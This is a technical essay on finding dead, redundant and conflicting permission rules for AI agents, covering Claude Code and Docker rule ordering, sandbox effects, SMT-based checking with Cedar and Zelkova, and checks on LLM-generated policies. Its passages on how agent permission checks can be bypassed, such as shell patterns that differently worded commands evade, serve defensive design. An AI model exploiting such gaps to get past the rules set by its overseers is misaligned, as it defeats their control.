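Network administrators faced these problems long before AI agents existed. A firewall typically compares each packet of network traffic with a list of rules and applies the first one that matches. Al-Shaer and Hamed (2004), in *Discovery of policy anomalies in distributed firewalls*, set out to identify every anomaly that such rules can produce. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, distinguish three relations between an earlier rule and a later one with the opposite effect:

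| Relation | Name | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier rule matches everything the later one matches | shadowing | critical error |
| The later rule matches everything the earlier one matches, and more | generalization | warning |
| Each rule matches some traffic that the other doesn't, and some that both match | correlation | warning |

A shadowed rule is a dead rule with the opposite effect to the rule that covers it. *FIREMAN* (Yuan, Mai and colleagues) gives an example with two rules. The first accepts all outgoing traffic from a company's network, and the second blocks traffic from part of that network to a port that the MyDoom worm used as a back door. The second rule is correct on its own but never applies.

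Al-Shaer and colleagues based their definitions on pairs of rules. Yuan and colleagues used binary decision diagrams to check a rule against several earlier rules at once. In one of their examples, two deny rules each block half of a range of addresses, and together they shadow a later rule that accepts the whole range, though neither does so alone.

### When the agent can also ask

Since Claude Code checks allow rules last, an allow rule *a* decides only calls that satisfy the following formula, in which *Ask* stands for all the ask rules joined by *or*:

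a ∧ ¬Deny ∧ ¬Ask

A broad ask rule makes a narrower allow rule dead. According to Anthropic's documentation, a matching ask rule triggers a prompt even when a more specific allow rule matches the same call. Someone who sets `Bash(git *)` to ask and `Bash(git commit *)` to allow will still get a prompt for every commit. To avoid these prompts, the user has to narrow the ask rule, for instance by listing only the `git` commands that need confirmation.

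Docker's runner checks allow rules before ask rules, so the same pair works as its author probably intended, with commits running without a prompt while other `git` commands can still prompt. A broad allow rule with a narrower ask rule fails there because the allow rule matches first. Docker advises users to narrow or remove the allow rule. Copying rules unchanged from one program to the other can therefore turn a working exception into a dead rule.

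The default decision can also leave an ask rule with no effect. In Docker's strict mode, every call not decided by an allow or deny rule already triggers a prompt. In the other three safety modes, the mode's own decision overrides ask rules from a configuration file. If nobody has chosen a mode for the session, read-only tools run without a prompt and all other tools require one, so an ask rule from a file changes the decision only for read-only tools.

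By this reasoning, neither of the two ask rules in Docker's sample configuration changes a decision in any mode. One covers `git push` and the other writes to a particular folder, and neither action uses a read-only tool. The rules can still matter if the user has installed hooks, which are scripts that approve or block calls, because an explicit ask rule prevents some hooks from approving the call. A checker that applied only the order "deny, allow, ask" would report both rules as useful.

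Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands, including `ls` and `grep`, without asking for permission, so an allow rule for `ls` is usually redundant. An ask or deny rule for `ls` still has an effect. To detect the redundancy, the checker has to add the built-in commands to the rule set as allow rules with the lowest priority.

The same settings file can also produce different decisions with and without a sandbox, which restricts what a shell command can reach on the computer. When sandboxing is on with its default setting, sandboxed commands outside plan mode can run without a prompt even if the user has set plain `Bash` to ask. An ask rule for a particular command, such as `Bash(git push *)`, still triggers a prompt.

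The program may also fail to apply rules in the intended order. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 2.1.74 of Claude Code fixed a bug that let users' allow rules bypass an organisation's ask rules. Before that fix, a checker using the intended order could have reported a user's allow rule as dead while the rule was letting calls through without a prompt.

### Two meanings of "conflict"

The package *boolean-algebra-engine*, the truth-table tool from the previous section, uses the word "conflict" differently. Its page on PyPI gives four rules for an agent that decides on loans. A means that the applicant has good credit, B that the applicant's income is verified and C that there is collateral:

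- Approve if A ∧ B.
- Reject if ¬A.
- Approve if C.
- Reject if ¬C.

The package reports two conflicting pairs: A ∧ B with ¬A, and C with ¬C. It flags two rules as conflicting if their conditions can never both hold. This is the right test for demands that must all be met. For example, if a prompt requires a report to be both under 500 and over 800 words, no report can comply.

Checking instructions two at a time can miss conflicts. An agent can follow any two of "reply by email or post", "don't use email" and "don't use post", but not all three. A checker should therefore also test all the instructions together.

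Unlike such demands, each loan rule gives a decision for certain applications, so two rules with opposing effects clash only if one application can meet both conditions. The pairs that the package reports can't clash, because no applicant has both good and bad credit, and no application both has and lacks collateral. The page's explanation that A ∧ B and ¬A "fire simultaneously when A=1" is wrong, because ¬A is false whenever A is true.

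The real conflicts are the other two pairs of an approval and a rejection. C conflicts with ¬A when an applicant has collateral but bad credit. A ∧ B conflicts with ¬C when an applicant has good credit and a verified income but no collateral. The package reports neither pair. The truth table shows the conflicts in three of its eight rows:

| A | B | C | Approvals that apply | Rejections that apply | Deny-overrides | First-match |
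|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | | ¬A, ¬C | reject | reject |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | **C** | **¬A** | reject | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | | ¬A, ¬C | reject | reject |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | **C** | **¬A** | reject | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | | ¬C | reject | reject |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | C | | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **A ∧ B** | **¬C** | reject | approve |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | A ∧ B, C | | approve | approve |

When rejections override approvals, the four rules reduce to A ∧ C, so the agent approves any applicant who has good credit and collateral. The rule A ∧ B is redundant because the agent rejects everyone without collateral, and rule C already approves everyone else whom A ∧ B covers. Whoever wrote that rule presumably wanted the agent to check incomes, but a verified income (B) never affects the decision. If the agent instead applies the first matching rule in the order above, income does matter for applicants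 without collateral.

A team can still use the package to look for this kind of conflict. For each pair of approval and rejection conditions, the team would join the two with *and*, run the package's function that reports whether a formula can be true, and treat "can be true" as a warning. The summary of the whole rule set can't replace this check, because the package receives the four conditions without their effects, and "approve" and "reject" appear only in comments that the program ignores.

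*A Verified Algorithm for Detecting Conflicts in XACML Access Control Rules*, by St-Martin and Felty, describes a program that looks for requests that one rule permits and another denies. The rules are in XACML, a standard language for access control. The program rewrites each condition as a list of alternatives without *not*, then compares the two rules' alternatives field by field. It reports a conflict if some pair of alternatives overlaps in every field and the rules have different effects.

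The example concerns university laboratories. One rule lets student 123 enter a research lab from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m., and a newer rule bars that student after 5 p.m. because of a violation. The two conflict between 5 p.m. and 11 p.m. The program finds five conflicting pairs among the six rules. Two of them involve the ordinary computing labs, although the new policy was supposed to cover only research labs. The rule encoding that policy applies to any location, so here the list of conflicts can also be used to find a rule that is broader than the policy.

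St-Martin and Felty used Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that their algorithm reports every conflict and only real ones. An earlier proof relied on an assumption that turned out to be inconsistent, and when they removed it, they had to correct the program in a few unusual cases. The proof covers a large part of XACML, but they had not yet tested how the program performs on large policies. They also suggest finding redundant rules by looking for overlaps between rules with the same effect. An overlapping rule is only a candidate, because it is redundant only if other rules cover it completely.

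### Exceptions and unintended conflicts

Many conflicts are deliberate, as when a deny rule makes an exception to a general allow rule. This is why Al-Shaer and colleagues rate generalization as only a warning. Yuan and colleagues do the same, and add that a tool can't determine whether such an overlap is a mistake without information about the administrator's intention.

Under deny-overrides, a checker can narrow down the doubtful cases by testing whether either rule matches a call that the other doesn't. If the allow rule matches every call that the deny rule matches, and others too, the deny rule is probably an exception. If the deny rule matches every call that the allow rule matches, the allow rule is dead, like the `aws s3 ls` rule in the first section. Docker's documentation gives another example, in which a user's global deny rule for `sudo*` blocks `sudo apt update` even though an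 agent's own configuration allows it.

A person has to judge partial overlaps. The allow pattern `git * main` and the deny pattern `git push *` from the first section both match pushes to `main`, but each also matches other commands. It's impossible to tell from the patterns alone whether whoever wrote the allow rule meant to include those pushes, so the most useful report shows a command that both patterns match and the decision it gets.

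Some systems give the more specific rule precedence. The policies in the experiments by Guarnieri and colleagues work this way, and a deny rule prevails when neither rule is more specific. In such systems, a narrow allow rule inside a broad deny rule is a normal exception, but the test for overridden rules under deny-overrides would wrongly flag it as overridden.

In Claude Code, an allow rule can't make an exception to a deny rule, but another deny rule can if it applies to file paths. In the same settings file, `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. The order of Claude Code's rules generally doesn't matter, but here the second entry has no effect if it comes first, because the exclamation mark only removes files from the rules listed before it. A checker that joined the two entries with *or* would produce the wrong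 condition, because the correct one is "ends in `.env` and is not `sample.env`".

A program could also remove conflicts by rewriting the rules so that they no longer overlap. St-Martin and Felty discuss a proposal by Huonder to do this without changing any decision. They object that the rewriting makes the policy harder to read and may leave the underlying mistake in place. In the loan example, the rewritten policy would still ignore verified incomes, but the conflict that might have led someone to notice this would be gone.

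### Redundant deny rules worth keeping

A deny rule can be redundant because no allow rule permits the calls it matches, or because other deny rules already block those that an allow rule permits. To find out whether it could protect against a future allow rule, the checker can drop the current allow rules from the test and ask whether this formula has a solution:

d ∧ ¬Deny′

If the formula has a solution, *d* blocks calls that no other deny rule blocks, and it would take effect as soon as someone allowed one of them. If the formula has no solution, no new allow rule can give *d* an effect, and someone would have to remove or narrow another deny rule before *d* mattered.

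In the five-rule example, ¬R ∧ ¬C passes this test because it alone would stop unconfirmed changes inside the project. In the previous section's overnight job example, a new allow rule mistakenly permitted unconfirmed changes at any time. ¬R ∧ ¬C would have blocked both those changes and the job itself, so the author would have discovered the clash on the first night.

Guarnieri and colleagues build some of this protection into their definition of redundancy. They count a rule as redundant only if, for each request it covers, another rule still applies and gives the same decision. A deny rule that only repeats the default is therefore not redundant by this definition. AWS's advice to keep forbid rules for restrictions that must always hold leads to the same result.

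Under first-match, a deny rule at the bottom of the list won't block requests that match a broad allow rule someone later adds above it. A deny rule meant as a safeguard therefore belongs near the top, or in a tier that ordinary users can't override.

The default decision can also change between modes. In Docker's restricted mode, the runner denies destructive commands such as `rm -rf` unless an allow rule covers them, so a deny rule for `rm -rf` may be redundant. In autonomous mode, every unmatched call runs, so the same deny rule may be needed to block the command. A checker should test such a rule in every mode the team uses before it recommends removing the rule.

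A rule that changes no decision can still have an effect. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names a whole tool removes that tool from the model's context. In `dontAsk` mode, which denies calls that would otherwise prompt the user, such a rule may block no additional calls. But without the rule, the tool would be back in the model's context, and the model could waste steps trying to use it.

Duplicate deny rules are also useful when a call has to pass two checkpoints, such as the agent's settings file and a gateway. If both have a deny rule, the call stays blocked even if a user edits the settings file. The firewall papers cover a similar case, in which traffic passes through several firewalls in a row. Yuan and colleagues treat a difference between these firewalls as an error only when one has an accept rule for traffic that an earlier one has already blocked. For agents, the corresponding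 fault is an allow rule in the settings file for a call that the gateway forbids.

Al-Shaer and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes prefer to have redundant rules, but still class them as errors because each one adds work to packet processing. This extra work matters less for an agent, which makes far fewer tool calls than a firewall handles packets. A better reason to delete a redundant deny rule is that it makes the file longer and harder to review, though a comment explaining why the rule is there can reduce that problem.

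Overridden allow rules are riskier to keep than overridden deny rules. If someone removes the global deny rule for `sudo*`, the agent's allow rule for `sudo apt update` immediately takes effect, perhaps years after anyone last thought about it. A forgotten allow rule can give the agent a permission that nobody intended, and the call it permits runs without a prompt, whereas a forgotten deny rule can at worst stop the agent from doing something useful, which the user will notice.

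## Checking conditions on amounts, paths and other tool arguments

Conditions on the arguments of a tool call are often linked by the meaning of numbers or text. "The amount is over 1,000" and "the amount is under 500" look like independent atoms to a minimiser or a SAT solver, but no refund meets both. A checker that doesn't know this gets all of the following cases wrong:

| Rules | With independent atoms | With the meaning of numbers |
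|---|---|---|
| deny if amount > 1000 and amount < 500 | can apply | never applies |
| allow if amount < 500 or amount > 200 | can fail to apply | always applies |
| allow if amount < 200; allow if amount < 500 | neither is redundant | the first is redundant |
| allow if amount < 500; deny if amount > 1000 | conflict | no conflict |

The checker misses a fault in each of the first three lines and raises a false alarm in the last. It reports a conflict when it finds a solution to a formula, and the solution it found in the last line can't occur.

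The team could supply the missing facts by hand, as with the two files in the `.env` example, but conditions on numbers require many of them. Ten different limits on one amount give 1,024 combinations of true and false, of which only 11 can occur. Facts about pairs of atoms aren't always enough either. For example, "the refund exceeds the order total", "the order total is over 1,000" and "the refund is under 500" can't all be true, although any two of them can.

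### Solvers that know about numbers and text

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver combines a SAT solver with procedures for particular kinds of data. Suppose a rule allows a refund when the amount is over 1,000 and either the amount is under 500 or a manager has approved. In a typical design, the SAT solver first assigns true or false to each basic condition, and it might make both "under 500" and "over 1,000" true. The arithmetic procedure then adds a constraint that these two can't both hold. The SAT solver next tries "over 1,000" with manager approval. The arithmetic procedure finds an amount that fits, so the result is a concrete call, such as an approved refund of 1,001.

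The solver also needs the type of each argument, because "over 499 and under 500" is a contradiction for whole numbers but not for amounts with cents.

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe how a program they call a symbolic compiler translates Cedar's types for a solver:

| In a Cedar rule | In the formula |
|---|---|
| whole number | a number with 64 binary digits |
| text | a string, with operations such as pattern matching |
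| set | a set, with membership and subset tests |
| user, resource or group | a labelled value, with a function that returns its attributes |
| membership in a group | a function that returns all the groups above a given user, resource or group |

Using 64-bit integers instead of unbounded ones matters because a calculation whose result doesn't fit in 64 bits produces an error. In Cedar, a request satisfies a rule only if the rule's condition evaluates to true, so a forbid rule that produces an error doesn't block the request. The compiler represents errors as a separate result, so a solver can search for inputs that cause them.

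Groups are harder to encode, because they form a hierarchy and a hierarchy can't contain loops. Cutler and colleagues give the example "team A is in team B and team B is in team A", which can never be true, but a solver given only the types can satisfy it by putting each team inside the other. Adding "no group is ever inside itself" as a statement about all groups would fix this, but such statements can make the solver run out of time or return "unknown". The compiler instead adds the statement only for the users, resources and groups that the rule can refer to, which is always a finite list.

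### One Cedar rule, from text to counterexample

Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, follows a single rule through the whole process. An online learning platform lets every user take introductory computer science courses:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"take", resource in Category::"CS")
when { resource.level == "100" };
```

The check tests whether this rule denies every request, which would make it useless. A schema defines the types and what they contain. In this example's schema, users take courses, each course has a level stored as text, and courses belong to categories, which can belong to other categories.

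The compiler handles one action at a time. For the action "take", the condition on the action is simply true and drops out, and the rule places no limit on the user. Two conditions on the course remain:

CS ∈ groups(course) ∧ level(course) = "100"

The compiler adds two facts about the hierarchy. The CS category is not inside itself, and if a course is in CS, it is also in every category that contains CS.

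The solver's solution is a course named "Lean 101" with level "100" in the categories "CS" and "All". The solution also wrongly places "All" inside itself. The added facts don't rule this out because they cover only the course and the CS category. A further program repairs the solution by keeping groups only for the items the rule refers to. In the resulting well-formed request, a user called Alice asks to take Lean 101. The rule permits this request, so it is a counterexample to the claim that the rule denies everything.

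If someone added the condition `resource.level == "200"` to the same rule, the formula would require one course to have both level "100" and level "200". The function for levels returns only one string per course, so the formula would have no solution, even without a separate constraint that the two levels exclude each other. The checker would then report that the rule never permits anything.

### Four checks on one rule set

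AWS released this compiler in June 2025 as part of Cedar Analysis, an open-source toolkit. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, the toolkit also includes a command-line program that passes the formulas to a solver called cvc5. AWS presents the program as a demonstration of what others could build, and its own gateway for agents uses Cedar Analysis to check generated rules. The command-line program looks for four faults within a rule set:

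| AWS's name | Meaning |
|---|---|
| shadowed permit | another permit rule already allows everything this one allows |
| impossible condition | a permit rule's conditions contradict each other |
| forbid override | a forbid rule blocks everything that a permit rule allows |
| complete denial | the rule set denies every request of a certain kind, such as every attempt by a user to view a photo |

Unlike the shadowed rules in the firewall papers, AWS's "shadowed permit" is simply a redundant rule.

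As AWS describes them, the first and third checks compare a permit rule with one other rule at a time. They would miss a permit rule that two other permit rules cover only together, like P ∧ C in the R/P/C example, and one that two forbid rules override only together. None of the four checks detects redundant forbid rules. AWS calls the checks a subset of what the compiler makes possible.

Torlak ran a similar demonstration tool on eight example applications published by Cedar's developers and found possible mistakes, either shadowing or redundancy, in three of them. That is a high rate for examples meant to teach the language, though eight applications are too few to estimate how common such faults are elsewhere. The typical query took less than 40 milliseconds, and no application took more than about seven seconds. But the largest application had only 15 rules and needed 448 queries. The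 number of pairs of rules grows with the square of the number of rules, so a set of several hundred would take far longer.

### Comparing two versions of a rule set

A solver can also compare the rules before and after an edit. It looks for a request that the new set allows and the old one denies, and then for a request of the opposite kind. The two answers give one of four verdicts:

| New set allows something the old one denied | New set denies something the old one allowed | Verdict |
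|---|---|---|
| no | no | equivalent |
| yes | no | more permissive |
| no | yes | less permissive |
| yes | yes | incomparable |

AWS demonstrates the comparison with a photo-sharing application. A single rule lets users view and comment on a photo if they own it, or if it is a PNG or JPEG file and not private. To make the rule easier to read, a developer splits it into three:

- Permit owners to view and comment on their photos.
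- Permit everyone to view and comment on PNG and JPEG files.
- Forbid viewing and commenting on private files.

Let O mean that the user owns the photo, I that it is one of the two image types, and X that it is private. The original rule is O ∨ (I ∧ ¬X), and the three new rules together are (O ∨ I) ∧ ¬X. They differ whenever O and X are both true, because the forbid rule also overrides the permit rule for owners. As a result, owners can no longer see their own private photos.

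The program reports the new set as "less permissive" for both viewing and commenting. The developer can fix this by deleting the forbid rule and adding `unless { resource.private }` to the second permit rule, so that the privacy condition applies only to people who aren't owners. The program then reports both actions as "equivalent".

A truth table with eight rows would reveal this fault without an SMT solver, because the three atoms are independent. The solver becomes necessary when an edit changes a number or a pattern. If the developer had also added GIF files to the second rule, for instance, the verdict would have been "incomparable", because strangers would have gained access to public GIFs while owners lost access to their private photos.

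Cutler and colleagues give an example of the opposite edit, merging two rules into one. In a to-do list application, a permit rule let any user create lists and see the lists they owned, and a forbid rule stopped interns from creating lists. The merged rule excluded interns from both actions. The solver's counterexample was an intern who asked to see his own lists.

Comparison can also test for redundant rules, which the four checks don't do. If the verdict is still "equivalent" after the team deletes a permit or forbid rule, that rule was redundant.

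Whether two sets of rules are equivalent depends on the schema as well as the rules. Cutler and colleagues replaced a rule for a list of actions with a separate rule for each action. The two versions were equivalent only because none of the listed actions had other actions grouped under it. Once the schema gained an action grouped under a listed one, the original rule covered it and the new rules did not. Adding a tool to an existing group can change what an agent's rules cover in the same way, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison after changes to the tools.

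### Comparing matches instead of decisions

A later version of Cedar's command-line tool lets users compare either decisions or matches, meaning the requests to which a rule's condition applies. According to Cedar's documentation, any two sets that contain only forbid rules produce the same decisions, because both deny everything. To check whether an edited forbid rule still blocks the same calls, a team therefore has to compare matches, or compare the complete rule sets that contain the two versions.

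The tool can also check whether two rules can match the same request. If a permit rule and a forbid rule can, they conflict, and the tool prints a request that both match. Other commands report whether a rule always matches, never matches or can end in an error.

Each run of the checker covers one type of user, one action and one type of resource. If a gateway maps every tool to its own action, the team has to repeat the check for each tool. The checker also skips policy templates, which are rules with blanks for a user or resource, and prints a warning, so a clean result for a set with templates is incomplete.

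### What the proofs guarantee

A mistake in the compiler could make a checker approve a faulty rule set. AWS therefore wrote the compiler in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved it sound and complete. Soundness means that any property the analysis confirms holds for every possible request. Completeness means that if the analysis reports a violation, some possible request violates the property.

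Torlak extended the proofs to the rest of the process, including the facts about hierarchies and the program that repairs the solver's solutions. The proofs are almost 22,000 lines long, about ten times as long as the programs they cover. They exposed subtle bugs in the code that simplifies formulas and handles errors. Torlak could then write and verify five analyses in one working day, including "denies everything", "allows everything" and "equivalent".

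The proofs behind these guarantees assume that the solver is correct. They also assume that requests follow the schema and that every user, resource or group named in a request exists. Torlak notes that otherwise a request with missing data could violate almost any interesting property.

AWS's internal analysis service doesn't run the Lean program either. It runs a version rewritten in Rust, a faster language, and its developers compare the two every day on random inputs. AWS's statement that the results "exactly match" behaviour in production therefore relies on proof for the Lean version and testing for the Rust version. This is still much stronger evidence than is available for most checkers.

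Completeness guarantees only that each counterexample is possible under the schema, so the checker can still raise false alarms about cases the application never produces. For example, if a shop's software never sends a refund larger than the order, but the schema doesn't record this limit, the checker can report a violation involving such a refund.

### Zelkova, the precedent

AWS had analysed access rules with SMT solvers for years before it released Cedar Analysis. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, which analyses the rules that control access to AWS customers' files, message queues and other resources. These rules use deny-overrides with deny as the default, so the formula for a rule set is Allow ∧ ¬Deny, as in the previous section.

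One example compares two policies for a university course. The first lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read both the exam and the answers. The second lets everyone read everything in the course folder, except that students can't read the answers. Zelkova verifies that the second policy allows everything the first one does. The reverse doesn't hold, because the second policy also lets people who are neither students nor assistants read the answers.

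Users can also write a requirement as a policy and have Zelkova check that the real rules never allow more than that policy does. The university's requirement permits reading only from its own network and permits all unrelated actions. A team with an agent could write "no refund over 1,000 without a manager's approval" as a policy and repeat the check after every edit. This check can find rules that allow too much even if they contain no contradictions or redundancy.

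A checker has to consider missing values. In another example, a condition on a message queue requires a specific source only if the request names one. A request that names no source meets the condition, so anyone can send messages, even though the condition seems to restrict the queue to a single source. Optional tool arguments carry the same risk. Cedar's validator, which checks rules against the schema, rejects a rule that reads an optional argument without first testing whether it is present.

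In 2018, other AWS services called Zelkova between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. It answered 99% of a sample of a million questions within 160 milliseconds. The abstract of a later talk, *Zelkova*, reports more than a billion solver queries a day. Exact analysis can therefore be fast enough to run at every edit, at least for rules as simple as AWS's access policies.

Zelkova returns "unknown" if it can't handle part of a policy or the solver runs out of time. Torlak describes Zelkova's translation as sound but not complete, which means a confirmed property holds but a reported violation may be a false alarm.

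### Patterns as sets of strings

A pattern with wildcards stands for the set of all strings that match it. The questions about rules then become questions about sets:

- An allow pattern is redundant if another allow pattern's set contains its whole set. `git status *` is redundant next to `git *`.
- An allow pattern and a deny pattern conflict if their sets overlap, as `git * main` and `git push *` do.
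- Several patterns can jointly contain another one, even if none of them does so alone.

Testing two patterns on sample strings can show that they overlap but can't prove that one contains the other, because a pattern usually matches infinitely many strings. The solver instead looks for a string that matches the first pattern but not the second. If none exists, the second pattern contains the first.

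For patterns with one or two asterisks, Backes and colleagues translate the fixed parts into simple conditions on the beginning, middle and end of the string. A string can meet these conditions without matching the pattern. For example, the pattern `ab*bc` requires a string that begins with "ab" and ends with "bc". The string "abc" does both, but it doesn't match because its single "b" would have to count twice. Zelkova explicitly excludes such cases.

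When a pattern has more asterisks, the order of its parts matters too, and Zelkova translates the pattern into an automaton. This is a simple machine that reads a string one character at a time and tracks how much of the pattern it has matched. To compare two patterns, a program runs both machines side by side and looks for a string that the first accepts and the second doesn't. The search always ends because the two machines have a finite number of combined states.

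General solvers can struggle with such patterns. Backes and colleagues report that Z3 and CVC4 couldn't determine whether any string matches `ab*b*b*b` but not `a*b*b*b`. No string does, because the first pattern requires everything the second does plus one more "b". AWS therefore added its own automaton-based solver to Zelkova, which runs the solvers in parallel and uses the first answer. In a million questions that had a solution, AWS's solver was the fastest only 525 times, but often when the others would never have finished.

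The problem is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. But Zelkova's response times suggest that most patterns people write in practice are easy to check.

Ranges of network addresses work similarly. A range that fixes the first 24 bits of an address lies inside one that fixes the first 16 if the first 16 bits are the same in both. A rule for the narrower range is then redundant if the same rule already applies to the wider one.

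The checker must interpret wildcards the same way as the program that enforces the rule. In many path patterns, a single asterisk stops at the next slash, so `docs/*` covers the files directly in `docs` but not those in its subfolders, and `docs/**` covers both. If a single asterisk also matches slashes, the two patterns mean the same thing. One file can also have several names, such as a relative and an absolute path, so comparing path patterns is reliable only if the enforcing program first converts each path to a standard form.

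### Why a command's text doesn't settle what it does

With a structured tool such as `process_refund`, a condition on the amount restricts the refund itself, provided the tool pays out the amount in the call. A pattern for a shell command restricts what the command does less directly, because it is checked only against the command's text. The shell runs that text as a program, and its effects also depend on the current folder, the machine's settings, the installed programs and the files they read.

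The allow rule `Bash(npm run *)` from the first section is an everyday example. The command `npm run build` runs whatever script the project's configuration lists under the name "build". When a colleague changes that script, the same approved command does something different, even though no rule has changed.

A proof about command patterns covers only the text of commands. If a solver proves that `git *` contains `git status *`, every command that matches the narrower pattern also matches the wider one. This kind of proof can't show that a deny pattern stops every command with a certain effect, because differently worded commands can have the same effect. That is a security problem for deny rules, since a checker can confirm that a rule blocks every string its pattern matches without showing that the agent can't delete a file.

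The checker also has to model how a command is processed before it is compared with a pattern. Claude Code applies its patterns to each part of a chained command, so a checker that applied them to the whole line would be analysing different rules from the ones Claude Code enforces.

More elaborate patterns still don't limit shell commands reliably. A team that needs a reliable limit can replace the shell command with a narrow tool that takes typed arguments, which makes the rules about those arguments worth analysing exactly. Or it can run the command in a sandbox, whose restrictions apply however the command is worded.

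### Languages that a solver can analyse, and rules that contain code

Cedar can offer exact answers because its designers limited what the language can express. Its rules have no general loops or side effects, and their order doesn't matter. A validator checks the type of every value in advance. Text matching is basic, and rules can search only sets and the group hierarchy. Each remaining feature can be translated into a decidable logic, meaning that in theory some procedure always ends with the right answer. In practice, a solver can still reach its time limit.

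Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent, is more expressive than Cedar because it lets policy writers define their own ways to combine rules and search through data. It is based on the query language Datalog, for which equivalence is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every pair of Datalog programs whether they always give the same answers. Cutler and colleagues therefore expect an exact analyser for Rego to be difficult to build. A checker could still handle many simple Rego policies.

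The problem is more severe when a rule calls arbitrary code, such as a hook script. No program can determine for every possible script whether it ever returns "allow". A checker for such rules has to give something up:

| Approach | What the team still gets | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| treat the script's answer as an unknown atom | findings that hold whatever the script returns | some faults go unnoticed, and some reported conflicts can't occur |
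| run the script on sample calls | real examples of faults | any assurance about calls outside the sample |
| analyse the script only up to a certain size of input | exact answers within that size | any assurance beyond it |
| answer "unknown" | no wrong answers about the script | an answer |

The first approach is often useful. Suppose an allow rule requires an amount under 500 and a script's approval, and a deny rule blocks every amount under 1,000. The deny rule overrides the allow rule whatever the script does, and a solver can prove this without reading the script. But if one script approves calls only on weekdays and another blocks calls only at weekends, a solver that doesn't read the scripts will report a conflict that never happens.

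If the same script appears in several rules, it may help to assume that it gives the same answer to the same call each time. This assumption fails for a script that reads the clock, consults a website or queries a language model. The checker then needs a separate unknown for each run of the script, so it can prove less.

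## Checking rules that a language model has written

A language model can turn a page of company policy into Cedar rules within seconds, but some of those rules may name tools that don't exist, apply to every call or never apply at all. Systems that generate rules therefore usually work in a loop:

1. A program converts the descriptions of the agent's tools into a schema.
2. The model reads the schema and the policy text and drafts rules.
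3. A checker compares the draft with the schema and then looks for logical faults.
4. If the checker finds any, the model receives the error messages and writes another draft.

The loop ends when a draft passes or the model runs out of attempts. How much a pass means depends on what the checker tests. Some checkers test only for general faults such as contradictions. Others compare the draft with an approved statement of what the rules should allow, or with the rules already in force.

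### Two stages in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy

In AWS's service, an administrator describes in plain English which tools an agent may call and when. One example in AWS's guide asks for a rule that lets the user `refund-agent` process refunds under $500. With the identifiers shortened, the model's translation looks like this:

```
permit (principal is OAuthUser,
        action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
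when {
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
  context.input.amount < 500
};
```

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes two stages of checks on such a draft. The first compares the draft with the schema, which has one action for each tool and a type for each argument, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*. This stage catches misspelt tool names, arguments that the tool doesn't have and comparisons between text and numbers. It can also catch `amount < 500` if the tool declares its amount as a `number` and not as an `integer`. The amount is then a decimal in Cedar, which compares decimals with a separate function.

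The second stage runs Cedar Analysis, the solver-based toolkit from the previous section, to find rules that allow or deny everything and rules with impossible conditions. In one of AWS's examples, a refund rule requires the customer's tier to be both "Gold" and "Platinum" because the writer mistakenly used *and* instead of *or*. In another, a discount rule applies to orders of at least 100 items, orders of fewer than 100 items, and orders from Platinum customers, so it covers every order.

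An impossible condition can be hard to notice in operation. When the gateway lists the available tools for the agent, it omits any that the rules would always deny. If the Gold-and-Platinum rule were the only one that permitted refunds, the refund tool would presumably disappear from that list. The developer would see an agent that never tries to issue a refund, with no denied calls in the log to explain why.

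The service returns each generated rule with its findings. PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets* lists the possible labels, and four of them appear to correspond to the tautologies and contradictions of the first section:

| | Condition always holds | Condition never holds |
|---|---|---|
| permit rule | `ALLOW_ALL` | `ALLOW_NONE` |
| forbid rule | `DENY_ALL` | `DENY_NONE` |

AWS's documentation refers to rules that are overly permissive, overly restrictive or ineffective. On this reading, `ALLOW_ALL` marks an overly permissive rule, `DENY_ALL` marks an overly restrictive one, and the two labels on the right mark ineffective rules. `DENY_NONE` is the more serious of those two. `NOT_TRANSLATABLE` marks a sentence that the service couldn't turn into a rule.

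AWS says that the loop significantly improves the accuracy of the generated rules, but gives no figure.

### Adding a new rule to the existing ones

A rule that is sound on its own can still conflict with others, so the service can run a further check when someone adds a rule. According to AWS's *Policy create and update*, this check covers the new rule and all existing rules in the same policy engine, the store of rules that one or more gateways use. In AWS's example of a conflict, a permit rule allows refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and a forbid rule blocks refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. The forbid rule blocks every call that the permit rule allows, so Gold customers get no refunds under this permit.

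One of two settings determines what happens next. With `FAIL_ON_ANY_FINDINGS`, the service rejects the new rule if it finds any fault. With `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS`, it checks only the schema and skips the logical analysis. A team that wants to accept one deliberate finding therefore has to give up all the other logical checks for that rule. The emergency shutdown from the first section is a likely case, because it denies everything on purpose. Classmethod's tutorial also uses `IGNORE_ALL_FINDINGS` when it adds its rule against violent prompts, so readers who copy the command will also skip the logical analysis.

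Even the strict setting can miss a rule that undoes another. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a bank rule that allows refunds only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. UTC, and only up to $2,500. The model translates it into a permit rule with two conditions. But a call needs to match only one permit rule, so these limits hold only as long as no other permit rule covers refunds. If a colleague later adds a rule permitting supervisors to refund up to $5,000 at any time, a consistency check will report nothing, because neither rule is contradictory or redundant and two permit rules can't conflict. A rule forbidding refunds outside those hours or above $2,500 would have kept the original limits in force.

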